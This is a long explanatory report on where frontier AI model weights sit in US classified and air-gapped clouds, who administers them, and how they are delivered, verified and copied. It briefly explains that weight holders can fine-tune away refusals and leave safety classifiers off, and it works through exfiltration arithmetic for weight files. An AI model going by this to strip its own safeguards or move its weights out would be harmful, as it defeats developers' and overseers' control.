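# Frontier AI model weights in classified and air-gapped government clouds

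## Classified networks, air gaps and the parties involved

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually sell access to their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, over the internet. The customer sends text to a distant data centre and gets text back. Armies and intelligence services cannot do this with secret material, because the networks that hold it have no link to the internet. Instead, the company or a partner installs a full copy of the model inside the classified network, on machines run by a cloud company, a defence contractor or the agency itself. By May 2026 the US Defense Department had announced agreements with eight technology firms to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

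### What it means to hold the weights

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them. The program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training sets the weights beforehand and is long and costly, but copying them costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

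A customer who uses the model over the internet never receives its weights. The company that trained the model (the developer) can log the customer's requests, block forbidden ones and close the account. These safeguards work only while the weights stay on machines the developer controls or can at least monitor.

Someone who has the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help and without the developer seeing the questions or answers. They can also copy the model and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Retraining is possible too. Training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, so this behavior is stored in the weights, and a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) on examples of compliance can weaken or remove it. The classifiers that screen requests and answers are separate programs, part of what developers call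 the safety stack, and whoever controls the machine can leave them switched off.

Holding the weights is a matter of degree, though. A technician may administer a server without being able to read everything on it, and a contract may forbid what the hardware allows. Confidential computing aims to limit what the technician can read by keeping data encrypted even while a chip is using it. Every delivery into a classified network therefore raises the questions of who holds the weights there, who can inspect them, and whether the heavily guarded facility protects them or only adds another copy that the developer cannot monitor.

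### Secret, top secret and permission to operate

Executive Order 13526 (text on govinfo) sets US classification levels by the harm that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Secret if that harm is "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if the damage is "exceptionally grave".

The Defense Department sorts its cloud data into numbered impact levels, set out in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The guide comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which also approves cloud services for the department. Levels 2 and 4 cover public information and controlled unclassified information. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers more sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers classified data up to secret. A model approved only at IL5 is therefore not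 yet on a classified network. For data above secret, which DISA's levels don't cover, the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement also refers to "IL7", which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

At IL6, the cloud company must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government customers and house it in a facility approved for classified work. Government tenants may share that infrastructure, separated only by software. DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial cloud. Every employee with access to the systems must be a US citizen and pass at least the background check for a secret clearance. Staff whose errors or misconduct could do damage across the government need a deeper investigation. Cleaners need either a check or an escort. Top-secret intelligence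 work usually takes place in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed room or building with its own accreditation.

Accredited space is scarce. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to large AI companies, announced in July 2026 that it would place its platform in SCIFs with the contractor Leidos, though the two firms had not yet signed definitive agreements. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) describes the plan as limited by clearance rather than chips, because the classified part of the business depends less on electrical power than on where an accredited rack can legally sit.

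Even in a cleared building with cleared staff, a system needs an authorization to operate before anyone can switch it on. This authorization is an official's formal decision to accept the remaining risk. For commercial clouds, DISA splits the decision in two. First, an accredited outside assessor tests the service, and DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization that covers only that service, not the whole company. Then an official at the agency that wants to use the service weighs the risk to the agency's own mission and signs the authorization to operate. The process is circular at IL6, because a company needs a facility clearance to get the provisional authorization and can get that clearance only through a government contract for classified work. A firm that already runs a secret cloud therefore has a long head start, and a developer without a cleared data centre has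 good reason to put its weights in someone else's.

### What an air gap separates

Most descriptions of these systems use the word "air-gapped". Josefowitz (2022) quoted a standard definition in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a mailing list on web certificate security. Under that definition, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand. Participants in that exchange were considering whether to rule out wireless connections too. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that in practice somebody copies the data to a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carries it across.

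An air gap separates one system from another, so a secret cloud that is air-gapped from the internet can still be connected to other classified networks. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret as having three regions more than 500 miles apart and a direct connection to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's secret-level network. SIPRNet reaches military units, other federal agencies and some contractors. Model weights in such a cloud are therefore on the same side of the air gap as a great many people and machines.

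Hardware behind an air gap comes in roughly three forms. The first is a classified cloud region, like Microsoft's, which is a set of data centres that a cloud company builds and runs with cleared staff only for secret or top-secret customers. The second is an air-gapped appliance, a self-contained cloud, usually several racks of servers, that runs on the customer's premises without any connection to the vendor. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff install its software by downloading the files on a machine with internet access, carrying them over on an external hard drive or thumb drive, and loading them. They also compare a checksum, a short code calculated from the files' contents, to check that nothing changed on the way. The checksum reveals tampering but doesn't prevent someone from keeping the drive. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed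 Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services with secret-level approval on this system, so large commercial models do run in this form.

An edge device is an even smaller machine in a rugged case for a ship, a vehicle or a forward base, and it can stay disconnected for as long as the mission requires. Google confusingly sells its edge device under the name "air-gapped appliance". The ready-made models listed for it in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025) were for speech recognition, translation and reading text in images, and none was a frontier model.

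Calling a system "air-gapped" does not establish who has the machine. Palmer, a Google executive, wrote that the company's isolated platform lets agencies "host, control, and manage" their infrastructure, and a few lines later that Google itself houses and manages the platform. Both can be true, since the same product can run in Google's data centres or at a forward site. The Defense Department also recognises other arrangements. A commercial company may own and operate a cloud on a military base. The department may order a private copy of a commercial cloud and have a contractor run it. A locked cage in a commercial data centre may count as "virtually on-premises" if the department extends its network into the cage and the operator meets a list of physical safeguards. DISA treats location, ownership and operation separately. Operation matters most here because the custodian, the organisation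 whose staff administer the machines, is in the best position to copy the weights, whoever owns the site.

### One question, five parties

A typical deployment involves five kinds of organisation. The developer trains the model and supplies the weights. The cloud company provides the machines and is often the weights' custodian. An integrator builds the model into software that officials can use. The agency is the customer, and its analysts query the model. The security accreditor decides whether the system may run. In the Defense Department, DISA and the agency's own authorizing official share that role. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops Gemini, builds the cloud and sometimes runs it. An agency can also be its own custodian.

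Integrators are the least familiar of the five parties. The best-known example is Palantir. Breaking Defense reported that users on classified networks reached Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven toolkit. By September 2026, however, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Integrators can also work lower in the stack. In the CoreWeave plan, Leidos was to handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and the fit with the agencies' missions. The Next Web said a commercial cloud company cannot do any of these for itself.

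Suppose an analyst wants a summary of last week's secret reports about a foreign port. In a common arrangement, the analyst logs in to a workstation on the secret network with a physical token and types the question into the integrator's application. The application checks which reports the analyst may read, fetches the relevant ones from the agency's database, and combines them with the question and some standing instructions into one long prompt. It sends the prompt to a model server in the same classified region. The cloud company owns this server, and its cleared administrators keep it running. The developer's weights are loaded in the memory of the server's chips. If the deployment includes a safety stack, classifiers check the prompt. The server then computes the answer word by word and returns it to the application, which adds links to the reports and shows it to the analyst. Logs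 of the exchange stay on the secret network.

Only the agency, the integrator and the cloud company handle the analyst's prompt, and the developer's own computers are not involved. If the analyst had put a harmless question to the same model over the internet, the prompt would have gone to servers that the developer runs or monitors. The developer may have cleared employees on site or an agreement to receive some reports, but it has to negotiate for these.

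DISA gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's cloud in a third company's data centre. The security rules bind all three, and the company that holds the government contract is responsible for the others. So when an integrator holds the contract, it must answer to the government for the machines that store another company's weights.

### Two secrets in one room

A classified deployment holds both government data (reports, analysts' questions and the model's answers) and the developer's model weights, and both are worth stealing. They sit on the same servers in the same facility, so the measures that protect the data also protect the weights to a large extent. A guard at the gate stops a thief who wants either one, and the lack of an internet connection makes it hard to steal a file of any kind.

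DISA designed its cloud rules to protect the government's information. An impact level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do. Under the ownership rules, the department owns the data it puts into the cloud, and the cloud company has no rights to it and may not mine it for purposes outside the contract. These rules protect the government from the vendor. A model developer is in the opposite position, because it has to trust the custodian's administrators, the integrator (which may also work with the developer's competitors) and the agency.

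Background checks have the same bias. Investigators try to establish whether a person will keep the government's secrets. That is some evidence of general honesty, but a cleared administrator who copies a model on an agency's orders has not betrayed the government. A cloud company's staff could get access to the weights through their work. DISA acknowledges that such staff, though not normally approved to see customers' data, "can potentially gain access to the information through their duties".

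The rule on data spills also protects the government's information without protecting the developer's control over its weights. Under the definition DISA uses, a spill happens when classified or controlled information reaches a system that isn't authorized to hold it. If somebody copies a set of weights from one secret system to another approved for the same material, no spill has occurred, even if the developer agreed to a single installation and never learns of the second. The developer has to rely on its contract or on technical barriers for protection against such copying.

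Protecting an agency's data sometimes makes the developer's weights harder to protect. An agency keeps its prompts secret by letting nothing leave the network, including the usage records a developer would normally use to notice that someone had misused or altered its model. If the agency fine-tunes the model on secret reports, the weights may also retain traces of them, in which case the file contains both the agency's secrets and the developer's.

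American policy has begun to address the models themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued that June, defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and it includes models among what needs protection. It gave officials 120 days to draw up baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies and to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure their most advanced technology. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described part of the memorandum's aim as guarding frontier models from foreign adversaries. Developers share that goal, but the memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge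 and approval. It therefore treats developers both as partners in protecting models from foreign theft and as parties who might interfere with models already in service.

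## Where the models are installed and who runs the machines

Most of the public evidence about classified installations comes from the companies that sell them. A cloud company announces that its secret or top-secret region now offers a model, which implies that the weights are on machines there. Agencies seldom confirm which models they use, and companies have little reason to announce deleting one. It is therefore easier to establish where weights have arrived since 2024 than where they are today.

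Custody matters most for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. These include Claude, Gemini, Grok 4 and OpenAI's main GPT models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, so a thief has little reason to take them from a secret network unless an agency has fine-tuned them on its own data.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a cloud cut off from the internet, so that US intelligence agencies could use it on top-secret material. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run in full isolation. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system. The model was static, so it could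 read users' files without learning from them, which kept secrets out of the weights. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief in charge, said only the US government could reach the network. But Microsoft had built the system, and presumably its own cleared staff ran it. When the system went live, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it before they could use it on real secrets.

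Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available in its air-gapped Secret and Top Secret clouds in January 2026, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026). The company said it had sped up the release for government customers, who had asked for faster access. It did not mention any role for OpenAI's employees.

OpenAI did not sign its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work until six weeks later. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had waited because it did not think its safeguards were ready. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) OpenAI's weights were already on secret and top-secret machines through Microsoft, so a developer's own contracts are an incomplete guide to where its models are. The February agreement excludes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the department's other intelligence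 agencies, which would need a new agreement. OpenAI did not say whether the exclusion applies to the copies Microsoft offers.

Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has been the main host for Anthropic's Claude. It launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud on 13 January 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025). Bedrock is a service that offers several developers' models through one interface. AWS told agencies that they would not have to manage any infrastructure, so Amazon administers the machines. It also said that it would not share their questions or documents with the model providers, which include Anthropic.

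Anthropic says in its answers to public-sector customers that Claude is also available in AWS's Secret region at IL6. It adds that a model cannot hold a government security authorization, because these certifications are for cloud services. The hosting platform holds the authorization, which gives Amazon considerable leverage over Anthropic, because a developer that wants to leave one classified cloud has to find another with its own authorization.

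Anthropic has also built a set of models, Claude Gov, only for US national security customers. At launch, Anthropic said that agencies at the highest level of national security had already deployed them and that only people working in classified environments could get access. The models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. Anthropic did not name the host, but whoever hosts Claude Gov has weights that Anthropic does not sell commercially, with some of the usual refusals trained out.

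Oracle is the third cloud company with a closed model at top secret. It offers Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in its Top Secret regions. Customers get dedicated clusters of chips that nobody else can reach, and Oracle says their data stays inside their own partition of the cloud. But in the same announcement, Oracle describes the Grok models as "hosted on the xAI platform". Perhaps Oracle reused a sentence about its commercial service, or perhaps xAI runs its own servers inside the classified region. If xAI does run the servers, it would have custody of its own weights, and Oracle would mainly provide the facility.

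Oracle (2026) counts ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers. They handle data ranging from public up to top secret and special access programs, which are secret projects with stricter access rules than the classification level alone requires. The company has not said how many of the ten contain Grok.

### Claude through Palantir

Most military users reached Claude through Palantir's software and never dealt directly with Amazon or Anthropic. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this arrangement. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), software that connects language models to an organisation's data. AIP provides the language functions of Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting.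 Officers can use these functions to ask questions about a set of documents, build an assistant for a recurring task or request possible courses of action. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months.

It is less clear whose servers held the weights. Reuters reported that Anthropic was working with both Palantir and AWS to deploy Claude in classified military and intelligence systems. Most likely, the weights were on AWS servers and Palantir's software sent queries to them, but neither account rules out a second copy on servers that Palantir administers.

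CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, but this does not establish that any allied government has a copy of a model's weights. An allied installation could run without a language model, or send its questions to servers under American control. One Maven feature uses a language model to help staff decide which intelligence products they may release to partner countries. Allies can receive the released products while the model stays on an American network.

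### "The only model" on classified networks

Two well-informed accounts seem to contradict the cloud companies. *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 23 February 2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems. CSIS calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy models there. But Microsoft had announced GPT-5.2 for its Secret and Top Secret clouds five weeks before the Axios report, and its GPT-4 system predated the partnership between Palantir and Anthropic by six months.

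Both sides can be right if "available" means different things, since a model may be ready in a cloud region while no military application uses it. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* made the narrower claim that, of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, only Anthropic had its models integrated into the department's classified workflows. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work and that he could not simply switch on a few others. It is also possible that Microsoft's early customers were mostly intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon's own programmes.

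Users care most about integration, but the installation date matters more for the safety of the weights, because someone can copy an idle model as easily as one in use.

### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped comes in several arrangements, and the custodian is different in each.

In the best-documented arrangement, Google keeps control of the machines. Palmer, the Google executive, announced in May 2025 that Gemini was available at IL6 and top secret. *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, an earlier announcement by Palmer, gives the clearest account of the division of control in the version that Google hosts. Google controls access to the infrastructure, while the agency controls access to the programs and data it runs there and can manage its own encryption keys. These powers protect the agency's data, but Google remains the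 custodian of Gemini because it both trained the model and administers the machines that hold it. Each such installation adds a location where Google must guard its weights, but Google does not have to trust an outside organisation with them.

At a forward site the developer may have less control, because an agency or a partner company could own the room, the racks or both. Cirrascale, a cloud company that specialises in AI hardware, sells one such service. It offers Gemini on Google's system, either connected or fully air-gapped, on hardware from suppliers such as Dell, and lists defense among its target industries. Its sales material describes the model as running on the customer's "own infrastructure" in one place and inside Cirrascale's infrastructure in another. In either case Cirrascale handles performance tuning and ongoing optimisation, so its engineers would probably have some access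 to the machines. The company names no classified customer, so it is only a possible custodian of secret-level Gemini copies.

It is unclear whether Gemini runs on Google's portable device. The device's published list of ready-made models contained no frontier model, but Google Cloud has since written that the IL6 authorization for the main system and the portable device lets the department use Gemini "at the edge and in disconnected environments". That statement covers both products together and would be true even if Gemini ran only on the larger racks. If Gemini does run on the portable device, custody of its weights is a serious concern, because a thief could carry off the whole machine.

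### OpenAI's models on a government supercomputer

The clearest example of a closed model on hardware that no vendor owns is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In August 2025 the laboratory began running OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its supercomputer Venado. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reported that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year (NNSA, 2025). The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said OpenAI's reasoning models were serving national security work on a government computing resource for the first time.

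Venado dates from 2024 and has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine a general processor with an AI accelerator. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it. They study, among other things, how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. NNSA did not name the organisation that administers the machine, but it is presumably the laboratory that houses it. The agency also did not say whether OpenAI keeps employees on site, though the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, was there for the launch.

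At Los Alamos, there is no cloud company between OpenAI and the government, so OpenAI has to ask the customer who has access to the model weights. OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud deployment and rules out edge devices, but Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, belongs to another part of the government.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said all eight would provide resources to deploy their technology at both IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". The department did not name the models or hosts, or give installation dates.

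A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement were already on contract and others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorization to operate on classified networks or whether some were on a faster path to it. For the largest developers, the announcement covered deals they had already made. xAI and OpenAI had both signed in February. A Google spokesperson described its new agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, according to Reuters, and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google confirmed the contract but not its details.

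Michael divided the eight into suppliers of closed models, suppliers of open models and infrastructure companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply closed models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply machines, although TechSpot notes that they also build models. Google belongs in both groups. The distinction matters for custody because an agreement with an infrastructure company may add no new weights, or it may put several developers' weights on that company's servers.

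Nvidia and Reflection are the open group. Nvidia's part centres on its Nemotron models, whose weights are public. Reflection, a young company backed by Nvidia, plans to publish its weights but had not released a model when it signed. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* suggested that the Pentagon might get private test versions. In that case, Reflection's weights would need the same protection as a closed model's until the company published them.

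Congress has had little more information than the public. In a letter to the defense secretary on 6 July 2026, Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for the full text of all eight agreements, any differences between them, and the department's reasons for choosing Reflection (Warren, 2026). She wrote that the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. Her questions were mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and targeting, and she did not ask who would store the weights or how many copies there would be.

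### What has been installed since

By September 2026, OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use on Maven. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Claude, as Vincent reported. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. His account is stronger evidence than a vendor's announcement because it comes from the customer and describes use. He did not say whose machines run OpenAI's and xAI's models.

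Microsoft and Amazon are both plausible hosts for ChatGPT. Microsoft already had GPT-5.2 at both classification levels. OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses when it reached its agreement in February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. In March, it signed a contract to sell its models through Amazon to US defense and government agencies for classified and unclassified work, Reuters reported. The first documented steps under that contract were at the unclassified levels. In June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval up to IL5 in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud regions for sensitive but unclassified government work. Two versions of GPT-5.6 followed in August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Approval in GovCloud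 does not carry over to Amazon's secret and top-secret regions.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, on 31 August, but only at IL5, which does not cover classified data. About 1.7 million people have used the portal. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said at an event in September that the department planned to extend frontier models to SIPRNet, the top-secret network JWICS and special access programs, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned that computing capacity would be hard to find and said the department should choose models of the right size for each job. A shortage of chips may therefore limit the number of frontier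 models on classified networks for a while and shift some work to smaller models.

Open models are being installed under a different arrangement. In June 2026 Palantir and Nvidia announced that Palantir would bring Nemotron into air-gapped government systems. Under the plan in Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can run customised versions on their own machines, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. Because the original models are open, the developer has no secret weights to protect.

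The supply of accredited machines is growing too. In June, Amazon launched a Secret Cloud for industry's classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). CoreWeave and Leidos plan to support both training and running models, and to link a central cloud to disconnected units in the field, according to The Next Web. Neither is evidence that a new copy of a frontier model has been installed, though both create places where one could be.

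Anthropic's weights may also be spreading to some parts of the government while others remove them. In May, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet publicly released, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. It is not known where the model ran or whether the network was classified.

### How many custodians

According to public statements, five organisations hold closed frontier weights on secret or top-secret machines: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Los Alamos. Google holds its own model, and the other four hold another company's weights. Four is a reasonable working estimate of outside custodians for December 2026, but the margin of error is wide. Amazon would not count if it has deleted Claude from its classified regions and not yet installed a replacement. Oracle would not count if xAI does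 run its own servers in Oracle's cloud. If neither counted, only Microsoft and Los Alamos would remain, assuming that both still have the models they announced.

The true number is more likely to be above four than below it. Palantir may administer some model servers itself, partners such as Cirrascale may have classified customers they do not name, and an agency may operate a Google system on its own premises. Intelligence agencies have reason to keep such arrangements quiet.

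There are more copies of the weights than organizations that hold them. Secret and top-secret networks are separate, so a model offered on both needs at least one copy on each. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each announced models at both levels, for a total of six environments. Oracle's top-secret regions and Venado bring the minimum to eight. A cloud with several regions may keep a copy in each, and every model server loads the weights into its own memory.

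In the table, "not disclosed" means that the companies and agencies left the point out of the announcements described above.

| Deployment | Model and date | Owner of site and hardware | Administrator of the machines | Developer presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Secret and Top Secret clouds | GPT-4-based model, May 2024 (top secret only); GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Hardware: Microsoft. Site: not disclosed | Microsoft (inferred) | Not disclosed |
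| Amazon Secret and Top Secret regions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at top secret, January 2025; Claude at secret, date not disclosed | Hardware: Amazon. Site: not disclosed | Amazon | Anthropic receives no customer content; staff not disclosed |
| Claude Gov | Date and versions not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Palantir's Maven | Claude, partnership announced November 2024; ChatGPT and Grok, in use by September 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; probably a cloud company | Cleared OpenAI engineers under its Pentagon agreement; others not disclosed |
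| Oracle Top Secret regions | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, date not disclosed | Hardware: Oracle. Site: not disclosed | Oracle or xAI; the announcement is ambiguous | Unclear |
| Google Distributed Cloud, Google-hosted | Gemini, by May 2025 | Google | Google | Google is the developer |
| Google Distributed Cloud at an agency or partner site | Gemini on offer; specific classified installations not disclosed | Agency or partner | Varies by arrangement | Varies by arrangement |
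| Venado, Los Alamos | OpenAI o-series, August 2025 | US government | Laboratory (inferred) | Not disclosed |
| Nemotron through Palantir | Open model, announced June 2026 | Agency | Agency, with Palantir's software | Not disclosed |

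## How weights are delivered, replaced and removed

Every copy of a model on a classified network starts as a file that somebody carries or sends across the air gap and, in principle, somebody eventually deletes. Several organisations handle the file in between, and most of them could keep a duplicate. The table shows the stages one copy goes through when a cloud company is the custodian. Developers and agencies publish little about this process, so much of the table is based on ordinary practice for bringing software into classified networks.

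| Step | Who holds the file | Who could keep a duplicate | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and encryption | Developer, or a cloud company that already has a commercial copy | Staff with access to the original | Hash, signature, release log |
| Crossing the air gap | Courier, or the operators of a one-way transfer device | Anyone who copies the drive or the computer that feeds the device | Courier's receipt or transfer log |
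| Scan and hash check | Custodian's import staff | The same staff; the delivery drive is itself a spare | Scan report, matching hash |
| Testing | Custodian and agency | Test teams, if they receive the file itself | Test results |
| Authorization | Custodian | Nobody new | Signed decision about the system |
| Loading and service | Custodian | Administrators of servers, storage and backups | Access and copying logs |
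| Replacement | Custodian, now with two versions | Anyone who keeps the old version as a fallback | Change record |
| Deletion | Nobody, if it is complete | Anyone with a copy missing from the inventory | Deletion log or signed certificate |

The custodian writes most of these records and keeps them on the classified network. A developer that wants to know how many copies of the weights exist therefore depends on the custodian, which is also best placed to make more copies.

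### One terabyte

Developers often store each weight in one byte rather than two when they put a model into service, because the model then runs faster and loses little quality. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive smaller than a pack of cards. Copying them to a drive that writes a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes.

The same file is eight trillion bits. A one-gigabit network link carries a billion bits per second, so the transfer takes about 2 hours 13 minutes if nothing else is using the link. A ten-gigabit link, common inside data centres, takes a little over 13 minutes.

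A courier can deliver a model's weights in an afternoon, but testing, approval and integration add weeks or months.

The size of the weights file makes theft harder in some places but not in others. The file is very large compared with the text that a model produces. If 10,000 analysts each received 20 answers a day, and each answer ran to 1,000 words (about 6 kilobytes), they would receive 1.2 gigabytes a day in total. If a checkpoint at the edge of the network let out only that much data, a thief would need more than two years to smuggle the weights through it.

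A terabyte transfer is unremarkable inside the data centre, because a model server may read the whole weight file from storage every time it starts. An administrator who makes one extra copy produces much the same traffic as a restart, and someone who walks out with a drive produces no network traffic.

### Packing the file and crossing the gap

The sender encrypts the file before it travels and sends the key separately, so that anyone who steals the drive gets only scrambled data. The sender also calculates a checksum, or hash, which the receiver checks against the file on arrival. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.

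A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after the sender hashed it. This works only if the expected hash arrives by a route the attacker does not control, since anyone who can swap the file on a drive can also swap a hash stored next to it. To solve this problem, the developer digitally signs the hash with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key obtained earlier.

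For its air-gapped system, Google Cloud accepts either SHA-256 or the older MD5 checksums. Attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so a dishonest supplier could submit one for inspection and deliver the other. Google's instructions cover the platform's own software, but Gemini's weights may be delivered under stricter rules.

The developer does not necessarily take part in moving the weights into a classified cloud. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models in its commercial cloud, and Amazon runs Claude in its own, so each can presumably copy the weights it already has into its classified regions. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's role in deploying Claude ends once it has provided the model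 to the department or a main contractor.

The file then crosses the gap in one of two ways. A one-way transfer device, often called a data diode, is an optical link with a transmitter at the less secret end and only a receiver at the other. No light can travel back, so nobody can use the link to take data out, and the receiver cannot report missing data. The sender therefore adds redundant data that the receiver can use to repair small gaps, and the hash check detects any remaining errors. A diode leaves no drive behind, but the computer that feeds it keeps a copy of the file until somebody clears it.

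A courier who delivers model weights on a drive leaves the drive behind. Under usual US practice, a writable drive takes on the classification of any system it connects to, so the developer generally cannot get it back. The drive is either shredded or stored in a safe. A stored drive still holds a complete copy of the model, which anyone with both the drive and the decryption key can read.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

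Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a delivery. In May 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of its reasoning model o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, for installation on the supercomputer Venado. Reporter Joshua Keating visited the laboratory eight months later, so he presumably heard about the delivery from people there. In its August 2025 announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that the model was o3 but did not mention its arrival.

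Vox reports that Venado moved to a secure network only in August, and that researchers first used the new system for a wide range of science. If so, the order was unusual, because OpenAI delivered the weights before the machine joined the classified network, and they entered that network about three months later, already on the supercomputer. In its 28 August announcement, NNSA dated the move only to "earlier this year", which is consistent with Vox's account but does not confirm it.

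OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model of around a terabyte would fit in one briefcase. The other briefcases may have held spare drives, or OpenAI may have split the file so that no single briefcase contained a working model. It is not known whether OpenAI's people took the drives back or the laboratory kept them. The guards protected the weights during transport, and after installation the weights' safety depended on the laboratory's staff and rules.

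### Testing, approval and loading

Import staff scan the package for malicious software when it arrives. Some older file formats for weights can include code that runs when a computer opens the file. Newer ones contain only numbers and labels, so a virus scanner has little to look for. Neither a scan nor a hash can show whether training gave the model hidden behavior, which is much harder to test for.

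According to the California order, the cloud companies and the department then test the security of each new Claude model and evaluate it independently before anyone approves it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise the tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not contest, though it had good reason to.

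Evaluators who only type prompts don't need the weights file. If the agency wants specialists to examine the weights directly, it has to give them the file or let them work on a machine that stores it, so more people could copy it.

The authorizing official then decides whether the system may run with the new model. This decision covers the system and its risks, and does not reliably indicate how many copies of the weights file exist.

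Loading the weights creates more copies. One terabyte is too much for the memory of most single AI chips, so ten or more chips with 100 gigabytes each have to share it. Each additional group of chips that serves users needs its own full copy. Servers may also keep the file on their own disks so that they can restart quickly. If a cloud has three regions, each with one main copy, one backup and ten servers that store the file locally, a single delivery results in 36 copies on disk, in addition to those in the chips' memory.

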